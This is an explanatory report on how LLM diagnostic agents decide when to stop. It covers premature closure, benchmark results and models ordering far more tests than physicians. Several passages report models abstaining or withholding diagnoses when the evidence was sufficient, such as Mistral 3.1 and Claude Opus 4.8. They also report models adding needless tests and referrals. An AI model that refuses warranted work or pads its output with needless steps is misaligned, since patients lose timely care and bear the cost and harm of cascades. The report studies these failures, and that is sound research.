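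The largest gap is in patients who needed few tests. MIMIC holds too little detail about patients who went home from the emergency department, so everyone in these simulations was ill enough to need a hospital bed. To test MIRA on milder illness, the researchers wrote 80 variations on real cases of pneumonia and clots in the lungs. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, but also 6 of the 20 patients with clots and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia who could safely have been treated at home.

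## Deciding when to stop, and the risk of premature closure

A diagnostic agent can ask good questions and order sensible tests but still stop too soon. It has to judge whether it has enough evidence, and even a very likely diagnosis does not always justify stopping.

### A likely diagnosis and an untested danger

In an invented example, a 66-year-old man has sudden, severe pain in his left side that runs down to the groin, and a urine test finds traces of blood. The agent assigns a probability of 92% to a kidney stone, 5% to several minor causes combined, and 3% to a leaking aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery. A leaking aneurysm can cause the same pain and kill within hours.

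If these probabilities are accurate and the agent stops here with 1,000 such patients, it will diagnose 920 correctly and send 30 home with a leaking aorta. A bedside ultrasound takes a few minutes. With a sensitivity and specificity of 98%, it would find 29 of the 30 aneurysms and raise 19 false alarms. A negative scan would lower the chance of an aneurysm to about 0.06%, but it would raise the probability of a kidney stone only from 92% to 95%, so an agent that considers only its leading diagnosis has little reason to order the scan.

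Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before gathering the evidence needed to rule out serious alternatives. Stopping before the scan is therefore premature closure for all 1,000 patients, including the 920 who do have a stone.

Anchoring is a different error from premature closure. An anchored agent orders the scan, receives a report of a widened aorta, and still favours a stone because that was its first idea. An agent can also misread the evidence, for example by judging an aorta three times the usual width to be normal. Ordering more tests would help an agent that closed early, but might not help one that anchored or misread the evidence.

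Acting early can also be right. If the man arrives pale with very low blood pressure, the agent should alert a surgical team immediately, because delay is so dangerous that the treatment threshold is very low. The agent can keep considering other diagnoses while the team prepares.

An agent can also stop too soon because it has found a real disease. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 28-year-old man with upper abdominal pain. The agent gave pancreatitis a 70% probability and a peptic ulcer 20%, confirmed pancreatitis with blood tests, and stopped. An ulcer had caused the pancreatitis by narrowing the gut, but the agent never ordered the routine test for the bacterium that causes many ulcers.

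### Five stopping rules

Many agents stop when their confidence in a diagnosis reaches a cutoff. With MedClarify's cutoff, the agent would settle on a kidney stone and stop before the scan. With a 95% cutoff, it would continue to the scan, but it would also keep testing after a negative result, when the probability of a stone is 94.8%. Even with accurate probabilities, the first cutoff stops the agent too early and the second too late, because neither depends on how dangerous the remaining diseases are.

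A fixed turn limit allows the agent as many turns for a sprained ankle as for a rare cancer. A budget stops the agent when the money runs out, even if some possible diagnoses are still untested. If earlier blood tests had used up this man's budget, he would not get the scan.

Another approach is to have a separate model call judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Feng and colleagues tried this on the cases they had used to measure calibration, letting the agent either commit to one of the ten diagnoses or wait for the next finding. When the agent proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model, known as the witness, has to explain which findings favour it over the alternatives and what is still missing. The software accepts the diagnosis only if the witness approves it and supports it with exact quotations from the record. Both calls can also use a reference collection of findings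 that distinguish similar diseases, compiled from other case reports. The table shows the results on 200 cases when the researchers removed the witness, the references or both.

| Model and setup | Answered too early | Never answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, neither | 52.5% | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, witness only | 47.0% | 6.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, references only | 19.5% | 0.5% | 72.0% |
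| Qwen3.8-27B, both | 15.0% | 2.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, neither | 28.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, witness only | 9.0% | 22.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, references only | 18.0% | 1.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, both | 15.0% | 8.5% | 86.5% |

For Qwen3.8-27B, the witness alone hardly reduced early answers, probably because it had the same gaps in knowledge as the model it was checking. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reduced early answers a lot but left more than a fifth of cases without a diagnosis. A separate judge can therefore fail by approving answers too easily or by withholding approval until the evidence runs out.

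In principle, the best rule is to stop only when no available result would change the patient's care. For the man with side pain, the rule correctly calls for a scan, because a positive result would send him to surgeons instead of home. Taken literally, though, it might never let an agent stop, because almost any test could change care if its result were surprising enough. The agent therefore has to weigh the chance of such a result against the cost of the test. When the probability of an aneurysm is 3%, finding one takes about 34 scans. Among patients whose first scan was negative, finding one would take about 1,600 repeat scans of the same accuracy. The rule also covers only the diseases the agent has thought of, so an agent that hasn't considered an aneurysm would see no value in the scan and stop.

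### How early models stop

Feng and colleagues also measured how nine models behaved without the witness or the references. Three other language models had marked the point in each case where the findings first excluded all nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases where the three agreed. Qwen3-8B answered before that point in 99% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 25% of cases with its thinking mode off and 97% with it on. When models waited until that point, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the early answers.

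Some kinds of evidence seem to prompt models to answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and told 11 models to wait until they had enough information to answer. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, almost always answered after reading only the question and its options, before it had any facts about the patient.

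The researchers then varied when the laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. When the results came on the second turn, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75% of cases. When the same results came in the middle, it first answered on the turn they arrived in 14% of cases, and when they came at the end, in 8%. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably only about 36 cases, but the difference is large. An agent that orders blood tests early may be prone to stop at the first striking result.

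Models are less likely to answer too soon when the danger is obvious. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. When a question lacked important context but hinted at an emergency, the models gave an inappropriately definite answer in 5% to 36% of cases, compared with 73% to 96% when the question lacked context and seemed low-risk. Models that rely on obvious signs of danger are therefore likely to answer too soon when a dangerous disease looks like a harmless one.

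The models in these experiments were given the evidence, but models also stop early when they have to request it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last, which included genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69, although this may be because stronger models do both better.

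The models' written reasoning met a published standard for good clinical reasoning 91% of the time, and the study identified errors such as premature closure and anchoring in only 9% of evaluations. Readers would therefore have had little warning of problems from the reasoning alone.

The same experiment shows why anchoring is hard to measure. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, 66% were still wrong or incomplete in the last round. But 51% of the diagnoses that were correct at first had also lost marks by then, mostly because the last round required the exact subtype of the cancer. Some of the apparent anchoring is therefore probably a failure to add detail.

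### Safe-Psych: diagnose, clarify or abstain

Psychiatry is a good setting for testing when agents stop, because a laboratory result seldom settles the diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Psych, a benchmark released in July 2026 and built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. The notes have up to five sections: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological testing, and other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged the whole note insufficient, and a third settled disagreements. About 9% of the notes were insufficient.

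The model receives one section of the case at a time. It can then diagnose, ask for clarification, or abstain. A diagnosis ends the case, and a request for clarification brings the next section. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 3.1, Qwen 3, two sizes of Gemma 3, and the medical models MedGemma and Med42.

With a neutral prompt, the great majority of diagnoses came too early. When the psychiatrists wanted more information after the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for it more than half of the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 less than 10%. These figures partly measure how closely the models followed instructions, because the neutral prompt asked for a diagnosis after every section and never mentioned that the model could ask for more information. They are still a useful warning, since a hospital could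 easily write a similar prompt.

In a second prompt, the researchers told the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Early diagnoses became much less common, but the models also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes contained enough evidence. The same trade-off appeared when models received the whole note at once and could abstain. The table gives averages over five runs for the four models that the researchers tested repeatedly.

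| Model | Diagnosed although the note was insufficient | Abstained although the note was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0% | 58.3% |

For every 1,000 notes like these, Mistral 3.1 would make about 41 fewer unsupported diagnoses than GPT-5.4 but decline to diagnose about 400 more patients whose notes were sufficient. Whether that is safer depends on what happens after the model declines. If a psychiatrist sees every patient anyway, the extra refusals mostly waste time, but in a service short of staff they could delay treatment for hundreds of people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason didn't resolve the trade-off.

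Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than premature ones, which supports waiting, though the cases that models diagnosed early may have differed in difficulty. The figures for insufficient notes are less certain because they come from only about 94 patients. GPT-5.4 classified the responses of every model, including its own, but its classifications agreed well with human reviewers'. The psychiatrists had read each full note before marking the earliest sufficient section, so they may have placed that point too early, which would make the benchmark lenient.

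### DynamicDx: misreading evidence or never seeking it

A wrong diagnosis doesn't show whether the agent misread the evidence it had or failed to obtain what it needed. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two failures using 71 videos of patients with neurological signs such as tremors, jerks and drooping eyelids. Five models watched a video, asked one batch of questions, ordered one batch of tests and gave a diagnosis. In a second condition, a clinician's written description of the sign replaced the video. In a third, the models watched the video and received the results that had settled the diagnosis in the original case report, without having to order them.

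| Model | Video, own choice of tests | Clinician's description, own choice of tests | Video, decisive results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 69.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.8% | 35.2% | 73.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 25.4% | 57.7% | 83.1% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 22.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 22.5% | 29.6% | 81.7% |

Correcting the models' perception helped some of them a lot, but giving them the decisive results helped all of them more. On their own, the models obtained only 16% to 29% of those results. One neurologist who worked through the same videos diagnosed 35.2% correctly and obtained 18.5% of the decisive results, so the cases were hard for people too.

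The third condition probably makes missing evidence look more important than it is. Giving a model only the decisive results also reveals which results matter and leaves no irrelevant ones to sort through. The charts were also partly artificial, because annotators or a language model with access to the diagnosis filled in results the case reports had left out.

When an agent never seeks a piece of evidence, premature closure isn't always the reason, either. In the main experiment, the models had only one chance to order tests. When Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, accuracy rose for three models and fell for two. Three of the five obtained a smaller share of the decisive results than they had with one round. Those three evidently needed a better idea of what to look for, which more rounds didn't give them. When the models listed possible causes from the video alone, at least 84%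 of the lists omitted the true cause.

### Good final diagnoses, poor differentials

The Mass General Brigham study mentioned at the start, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), points to a similar weakness at the beginning of a case. It took 21 models through 29 teaching cases, from the differential diagnosis to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential, but Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all of them reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with complete information.

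Both figures need qualification. *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that failure rates for the final diagnosis ranged from 9% for the best models to nearly 40%. The failure rate for differentials is very strict, because it counts an answer as a failure if it omits one correct disease or includes one wrong one. By average accuracy, the gap between differentials and final diagnoses was much smaller but still substantial, at about 21 percentage points. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off.

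Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. Their experiment can't show this directly, because the models received the next set of findings regardless of their answers and so never had to decide when to stop. It does show that stopping would be risky, because an agent with a poor differential can't tell which dangerous diseases it has yet to exclude.

### Measuring early commitment

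Final accuracy counts a lucky guess as fully correct, so a better measure compares an agent's accuracy when it stops with its accuracy after seeing all the evidence. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's first answers on 600 exam cases were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%.

Researchers can also force an agent to continue after it tries to stop, then count how many diagnoses improve and how many get worse. GPT-5-mini changed from wrong to right in 20% of those exam cases and from right to wrong in only 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, worsened more diagnoses than it improved, so forced continuation is informative only if the model can use the extra evidence. Feng and colleagues blocked early answers until the evidence was sufficient, and accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. But their setup supplied new findings automatically and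 lifted the block at a point marked in advance. In a clinic, each new finding would require another question or test, and nobody could mark that point beforehand.

The most important measure for safety is how many serious alternatives the agent has left untested. For each patient, doctors could list the dangerous diseases that fit the early findings, then count those still likely enough to investigate when the agent stops. The agent that stopped at a kidney stone would score 92% for accuracy but fail this measure every time. CaRDI's evaluation used a similar measure, counting the severe diseases missing from the final list, but a disease can be on that list without anyone having tested for it.

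### Remedies and the tests they add

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told models they could abstain. The models still picked an answer about 70% of the time, and a prompt stressing safety lowered that to 48%. On HealthBench, the same prompt reduced inappropriate answers by only 4 to 8 percentage points, but it didn't make the models more hesitant when a direct answer was appropriate. The prompt is worth using, but it leaves most of the problem in place.

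Software can also wait to ask for a diagnosis until it has presented all the evidence. GPT-5-mini was right in 95% of Fang and colleagues' exam cases when the question came last. Unlike an exam case, though, a hospital workup has no natural end, because the hospital can always run another test.

A challenger role, such as the one in DxO, makes the model argue against its leading diagnosis before stopping. For the man with side pain, a good challenger would bring up the aneurysm. But a model can nearly always suggest another disease, and each objection may lead to another test. Requiring the challenger to name a result that would change the patient's care should limit these extra tests.

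Longer lists of possible causes carry the same risk. Li and colleagues added causes from the medical literature to the models' own lists, which raised the share of lists containing the true cause from at most 10% to more than 60%, but accuracy rose significantly for only two of the five models. For some models, an equally long list of unrelated causes helped about as much, so considering more possibilities of any kind seems to account for much of the benefit.

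A stricter remedy is to make the agent exclude a fixed set of dangerous diseases for each complaint. Questions and a physical examination can exclude many of them without further tests. Testing for every disease would produce many false positives. With five tests that each have a specificity of 95% and independent errors, 23% of patients who have none of the five diseases would get at least one false positive. The agent should therefore consider every disease on the list, but test only for those that remain likely enough after the history and examination.

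Abstention passes the decision to a clinician, who may then order the tests that the agent did not. But the agent has to abstain selectively. Without the software that Feng and colleagues added, Claude Opus 4.8 left 60% of their cases unanswered, even though the evidence eventually became sufficient in all of them. If the agent abstains without explaining why, the clinician has to start again. For the man with side pain, it could report that a kidney stone is likely but that nobody has excluded a leaking aneurysm, so the clinician would know which scan to order.

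## Unnecessary tests and the harm they do

Making an agent rule out more diseases leads it to order more tests, and some of those tests will not help the patient. A test is unnecessary if none of its possible results would improve the patient's care enough to justify its cost and harm, even if the test is accurate and finds something. Some of the harm comes from the test itself, but much of it comes later, from what people do about the result.

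### Harm from the test itself

Even blood tests can harm patients when a hospital repeats them every day. Salisbury and colleagues studied 17,676 heart-attack patients for a 2011 paper in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. For every 50 millilitres of blood drawn for testing, a patient's risk of developing moderate or severe anaemia in hospital was 18% higher. Sicker patients have more blood drawn, so the testing probably doesn't account for all of that increase.

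CT scans use radiation, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, Smith-Bindman and colleagues projected that the 93 million CT examinations done in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or about one for every 900 examinations. They used models of radiation risk because nobody can trace an individual cancer to a scan. Many scans also require an injected contrast dye, which can cause allergic reactions, occasionally severe ones. Doctors disagree about how often the dye harms the kidneys.

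Biopsies are riskier. Wiener and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2011) studied 15,865 patients who had a needle biopsy of a spot on the lung. Of these patients, 15% had a partly or fully collapsed lung, 6.6% needed a chest tube for the collapse, and 1% had serious bleeding.

A test also takes time. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of an epidural haematoma, a bleed inside the skull that needs surgery quickly. An extra scan could harm the patient far more by delaying the operation than by exposing them to radiation.

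### How healthy people get abnormal results

Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood value to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 gets an abnormal result on any given test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With ten tests, it is 40%. A comprehensive metabolic panel, which a doctor can request in a single order, reports 14 values. For 14 independent tests, the chance is 51%.

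The real percentages are lower, because many blood values rise and fall together. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, are two ways of measuring red blood cells and tend to be abnormal in the same people. Twenty tests still produce an average of one false alarm per healthy person, but the correlation concentrates them in fewer people.

Few of these abnormal results mean disease, because most of the people tested are healthy. If five of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about a cold have an underactive thyroid, only 9% of the abnormal results from a thyroid test with 95% sensitivity and specificity would come from people with the condition. Repeating the test would catch a mishandled sample, but someone whose usual level lies just outside the normal range would probably get another abnormal result. An agent that tries to explain every abnormal finding would do worse than an experienced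 doctor, who often ignores a slightly abnormal value in a healthy person.

### Cascades and overdiagnosis

A testing cascade is the chain of further tests and treatments that follows an incidental or false-positive result. In a 2019 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ganguli and colleagues measured one kind of cascade using the records of 110,183 Medicare patients who had cataract surgery. The operation is so safe that guidelines advise against routinely recording the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG) beforehand. Of the 12,408 patients who had an ECG anyway, 15.9% later had at least one event that could have been part of a cascade, such as another heart test or a first visit to a cardiologist.

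Some of those patients would have seen a cardiologist anyway. The ECG group had 5 to 11 more events per 100 people than patients who had no ECG, depending on the analysis. The researchers estimated that the extra care cost Medicare up to $35 million a year, while the ECGs themselves cost $3.3 million. A simulation that charges an agent only for the tests it orders could therefore miss most of the cost of a poor decision.

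In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2003, Jarvik and colleagues assigned 380 patients with low back pain to either an MRI or an X-ray. The two groups were about equally disabled a year later, but ten people in the MRI group had back surgery, compared with four in the X-ray group. That difference could be due to chance. In a much larger study of US veterans, published by Jacobs and colleagues in 2020, 1.48% of those who had an early MRI for uncomplicated back pain had surgery, compared with 0.12% of those who did not. People in worse pain are more likely to get a scan, so the MRI can't be responsible for the whole gap, but both studies found more surgery among patients who had one.

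Cascades sometimes help patients. In a 2019 survey of 376 American internists by Ganguli and colleagues, 91% had seen a cascade after an incidental finding in their own patients turn up something important and treatable. About 68% recalled a cascade causing a patient psychological harm, and 16% recalled physical harm. Doctors are likely to remember the dramatic cases, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs, but they help explain why doctors find it hard to leave an abnormal result alone.

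Overdiagnosis is harder to notice than a false positive because the test correctly finds a disease, but one that would never have caused the patient any trouble. In the best-known example, ultrasound screening for thyroid cancer became common in South Korea, and the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, but the death rate hardly changed. Ahn, Kim and Welch, who described this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, noted that nearly all of these patients had surgery. The surgery damaged the glands that control calcium in about 11% of those who had it and paralysed a vocal cord in 2%.

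### What models order at ordinary visits

Most experiments with diagnostic agents use seriously ill patients, so they can't show how much an agent would test people who need little or nothing. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and colleagues came closer to showing this in an October 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, which compared the plans that language models and doctors wrote for the same patients.

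According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), researchers took 200 de-identified outpatient and emergency notes from MTSamples, a public collection. They gave 20 general-purpose models the information each patient had presented with, and each model wrote a care plan. Other language models then extracted the orders from these plans and from the treating physicians' plans, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates.

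| Average per visit | Treating physicians | 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Specialist referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |
| New medicines | 0.59 | 1.14 |

(The referral figures are the totals minus the cost of tests.)

The models' plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. The averages for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599, so even the cheapest system's plans cost more than twice as much as the physicians'. Tests and referrals contributed almost equally to the extra cost, but the models spent about five times as much as the physicians on referrals and only two and a half times as much on tests. Referrals may also prove more expensive than tests in the long run, since a specialist can order further tests that these totals don't include.

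Much of the extra testing was at visits where the physician had ordered none. Physicians ordered no diagnostic test at 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests at 60 to 105 of those visits (45% to 79%). The most common additions were a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel, a cholesterol panel, a thyroid test and haemoglobin A1c, which measures average blood sugar over several weeks. Each is cheap and nearly harmless on its own. Together they report well over 20 values, so a healthy patient who had all five tests would more likely than not have at least one abnormal result to follow up.

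Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that, of 24 systems tested, the four built for medicine recommended care no more sparingly than the general-purpose chatbots. Yesil's *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (2026) reports that the medical systems' plans cost between 2.7 and 3.5 times as much as the physicians'.

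### Asking for restraint

Yesil also reports that prompting the models to consider cost lowered the cost of their plans from 3.2 to 2.5 times that of the physicians' plans, or from roughly $314 to $243 per visit. A stricter prompt to be parsimonious but safe lowered it to 1.4 times, or about $136 per visit.

This is a large effect for a change of wording, and it suggests that a hospital could prevent much of the over-ordering by changing the prompt. It also means that two hospitals could run the same model and get very different bills. But the cheaper plan may not be better, because the strict prompt may have removed a needed heart test along with the cholesterol panels. A comparison of costs would count both as savings, so researchers would have to grade whether each removed order was needed.

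### Is the physician's note the right standard?

The physicians' plans are a reasonable benchmark for cost but a much weaker one for good care. When a plan leaves out a blood test, the patient may have had one last month, or the doctor may have ordered it without writing it in the note or simply forgotten it. In the *NEJM AI* paper, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines in including a test or other order that the physician had omitted. Some of the extra $217 per visit therefore paid for useful care. If the omissions were spread evenly, the models recommended roughly $1,100 of extra care for each plan that caught one. Whether that is good value depends on whether the test finds a problem such as untreated diabetes or only confirms that a healthy person is healthy.

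Nobody carried out the models' plans, so the study has no data on patients' health. It did not measure the diseases that the added tests would have found or the cascades they would have started. The $314 is the cost of what the models recommended, and a real clinician would presumably have followed only some of their advice.

Reviewers who see only the written record can also overrate a thorough plan. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger standard at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers there drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics saw and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Laboratory tests checked for several common conditions.

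The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests and more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without significantly increasing the amount of disease found. This is one project in two clinics, and its health workers had less training than the American physicians in the *NEJM AI* study. Even so, it is a good reason to be careful with the finding that nearly a fifth of AI plans caught an omission, because that judgement also came from reading notes.

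### When models do hold back

Another study from October 2026 seems at first to contradict the cost study. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, tested six commercial models on low-value care and published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (2026), they wrote 225 scenarios around 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments to avoid. Some scenarios described a patient who needed no test or treatment, and matching ones added details that made the test or treatment appropriate, so a model could not succeed by always refusing.

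Swan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that the models correctly did not recommend care in 94.6% of cases where it was unnecessary, and wrongly advised against it in only 0.6% of cases where it was needed. They did much worse on two tests that doctors are often unsure about. They recommended an unnecessary ECG for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and an unnecessary ultrasound for small thyroid nodules found by chance in 42.8%. Both tests can start the kinds of cascade described above. Rates of unnecessary testing on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model.

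These results can fit with the *NEJM AI* study. Each Israeli scenario concerned one well-known piece of advice, whereas a model writing a whole plan has many chances to add an unnecessary test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly recommends each of 15 possible tests 5.4% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Then 57% of its plans will contain at least one unnecessary test, so a model that is right about nearly every test when asked could still over-order at most visits. The models had probably also read the Choosing Wisely advice during training, because the lists are widely available online, but they may not apply it when nobody mentions waste.

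### Doctors' own overuse and underuse

Doctors know these lists too, but they still order a lot of low-value care. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists and 898,365 of their Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a test of medical knowledge were less likely to receive at least one of 25 low-value services during the year, but about 31% still did. So a model that matched its doctors' habits would still order many unnecessary tests.

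Doctors also fail to order tests that patients need. Zhi and colleagues pooled 42 studies of laboratory testing in a 2013 *PLOS ONE* paper. On average, 21% of the tests doctors ordered were inappropriate, and doctors failed to order 45% of appropriate tests. Researchers tend to study tests they already suspect doctors of misusing, so these averages are probably too high for medicine as a whole. They still make it unlikely that the doctors in the *NEJM AI* notes were right every time they ordered nothing.

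The comparison therefore can't show how much of the models' extra testing was unnecessary. But it is hard to believe that most of it was needed, because the models mostly added the same few panels whatever the patient had come in for, while doctors' omissions are spread over many different tests.

Doctors' habits are slow to change. *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a programme that gave six health systems money, teaching and scorecards comparing each doctor with others. The share of patients who received any of nine low-value services fell by 1.1 percentage points compared with 12 other systems, a relative drop of about 10%. The *NEJM AI* team removed most of its models' excess cost with a prompt. However, the Virginia programme involved real patients, and its evaluation found no increase in adverse events. Nobody has yet shown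 that for the prompt.

### Why models may order too much

The best-supported explanation is that a model has no reason to limit testing unless it is given one. The effect of the prompts is direct evidence for this. Training experiments also support it, since removing the price penalty from CDPR's reward more than doubled the cost of its tests without making it more accurate. Neither result shows why models order more tests by default rather than fewer, so something else must also be involved.

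Models may order unnecessary tests because training rewards thorough answers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people seem to like complete responses. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, evaluators gave Gemini-2 an average of 4.56 out of 5 and appeared to favour the models' long, structured answers over clinicians' brief ones. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including what was important. An evaluator can easily spot a missing test, but the harm from an extra one happens later and to someone else. The study shows a bias in the evaluators, but whether the same bias causes over-ordering is untested. A proper test would train one copy of a model on brief answers and another on thorough ones, then compare the tests they order.

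Doctors sometimes practice defensive medicine, ordering tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a model trained on their writing may copy the habit. Legal Theory Blog's *Aran, Perry & Shelly on Legal Defensibility and Medical Procedure Escalation* (2026) gives the abstract of a study of models on malpractice cases. Models whose advice better met the legal standard of care generally recommended more procedures at a higher cost. This association across models doesn't show that any of them orders tests because of the law. Some models also provided similar or better legal protection at a lower cost, so a hospital need not accept heavy testing to get legally safe advice.

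The models also can't see the patient. A doctor who watches a child run around the waiting room learns something that may never reach the notes, and can safely decide to wait. A model has only the text, and ordering a test is one of the few ways it can get more information. This explanation for the models' higher spending is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by having other doctors write plans from the same 200 notes. If those plans also cost much more than the treating physicians' plans, missing information would explain part of the gap.

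A poor differential diagnosis might have the same effect. In an interview with Medical Economics, a researcher who had found models weak at early differentials asked whether the models might order too many tests, or delay a stroke patient's care, while investigating diseases that should not have been on the list. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the cost of testing either.

### Why DxO cost less than doctors

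In Microsoft's simulation, the budgeted version of DxO cost about a fifth less per case than the doctors, while the models in *NEJM AI* cost three times as much as the doctors they were compared with. Commentators have used the first result as evidence that AI can lower the cost of diagnosis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), for instance, lists the "diagnostic orchestrator" among the ways models outperform physicians. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in almost everything that affects cost.

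The patients were very different. SDBench's journal cases were all serious and hard to diagnose, and the doctors spent nearly $3,000 on each. A system that suggests the right disease early can save money on such cases by skipping tests for the wrong ones. At two-thirds of the visits in *NEJM AI*, the doctor spent nothing on tests, so a model could only match that spending or exceed it.

DxO also received the results of each round before ordering more tests, and could ask the patient questions. The models in the cost study wrote their whole plan at once from a note. They could not drop a test after an earlier result made it pointless, so a cautious plan would list every test that might be needed.

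The third and probably most important difference is the budget. The low-cost version of DxO had a spending limit and a role assigned to argue for cheaper tests. OpenAI's o3 had neither with SDBench's baseline prompt, and its diagnostic work-ups cost about 2.6 times as much as the doctors', close to the 3.2 times in *NEJM AI*. Instructions to economise cut spending by more than half in both experiments. These results suggest that, for both rare and common illnesses, a capable model tends to order too many tests unless its designers give it a reason not to.

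Whether a system like DxO would save a clinic money depends on its mix of patients. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 visits are difficult enough for the system to save $567 each, the gap in Microsoft's preprint, and that it adds $217 to each of the other 990. It would save $5,670 on the difficult cases and add about $215,000 to the rest. More than a quarter of all visits would have to be difficult for it to break even. With the strict prompt from *NEJM AI*, the added cost of ordinary visits would be about $39,000, still nearly seven times the saving. These totals are rough because the two studies used different price lists, and nobody has run DxO on patients with minor complaints to measure the actual spending.

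## Clinician approval of test orders

A better prompt or a spending limit can reduce the number of unnecessary tests an agent proposes. Clinician approval addresses the rest by requiring an authorised clinician to review each order before anyone carries it out. Approval is less useful against premature closure, because the reviewer sees only the tests the agent proposes. In the earlier example of the man with pain in his side, an agent that settled on a kidney stone would not propose an ultrasound. A clinician would notice the missing test only by thinking through the whole case, which takes much longer than reading an order.

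The protection also depends on how carefully the reviewer works. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders, of which 100 are unnecessary. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the unnecessary orders and 5% of the useful ones stops 60 unnecessary tests and 45 useful ones. A hurried reviewer who rejects 10% and 1%, respectively, stops 10 unnecessary tests and 9 useful ones. In both cases, the hospital could truthfully report that a clinician had approved every test performed.

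### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who sees the patient | Who can stop an order | Who follows up the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | A clinician | The clinician, by not writing it | The clinician who wrote it |
| The agent drafts an order for signature | A clinician, or only the agent until someone reviews the draft | The clinician, by not signing it | The clinician who signed it, or a named colleague |
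| The agent orders within a preapproved protocol | Often only the agent or a nurse at first | Software, if the order breaks the protocol, or a clinician who sees it in time | A clinician named in the protocol |
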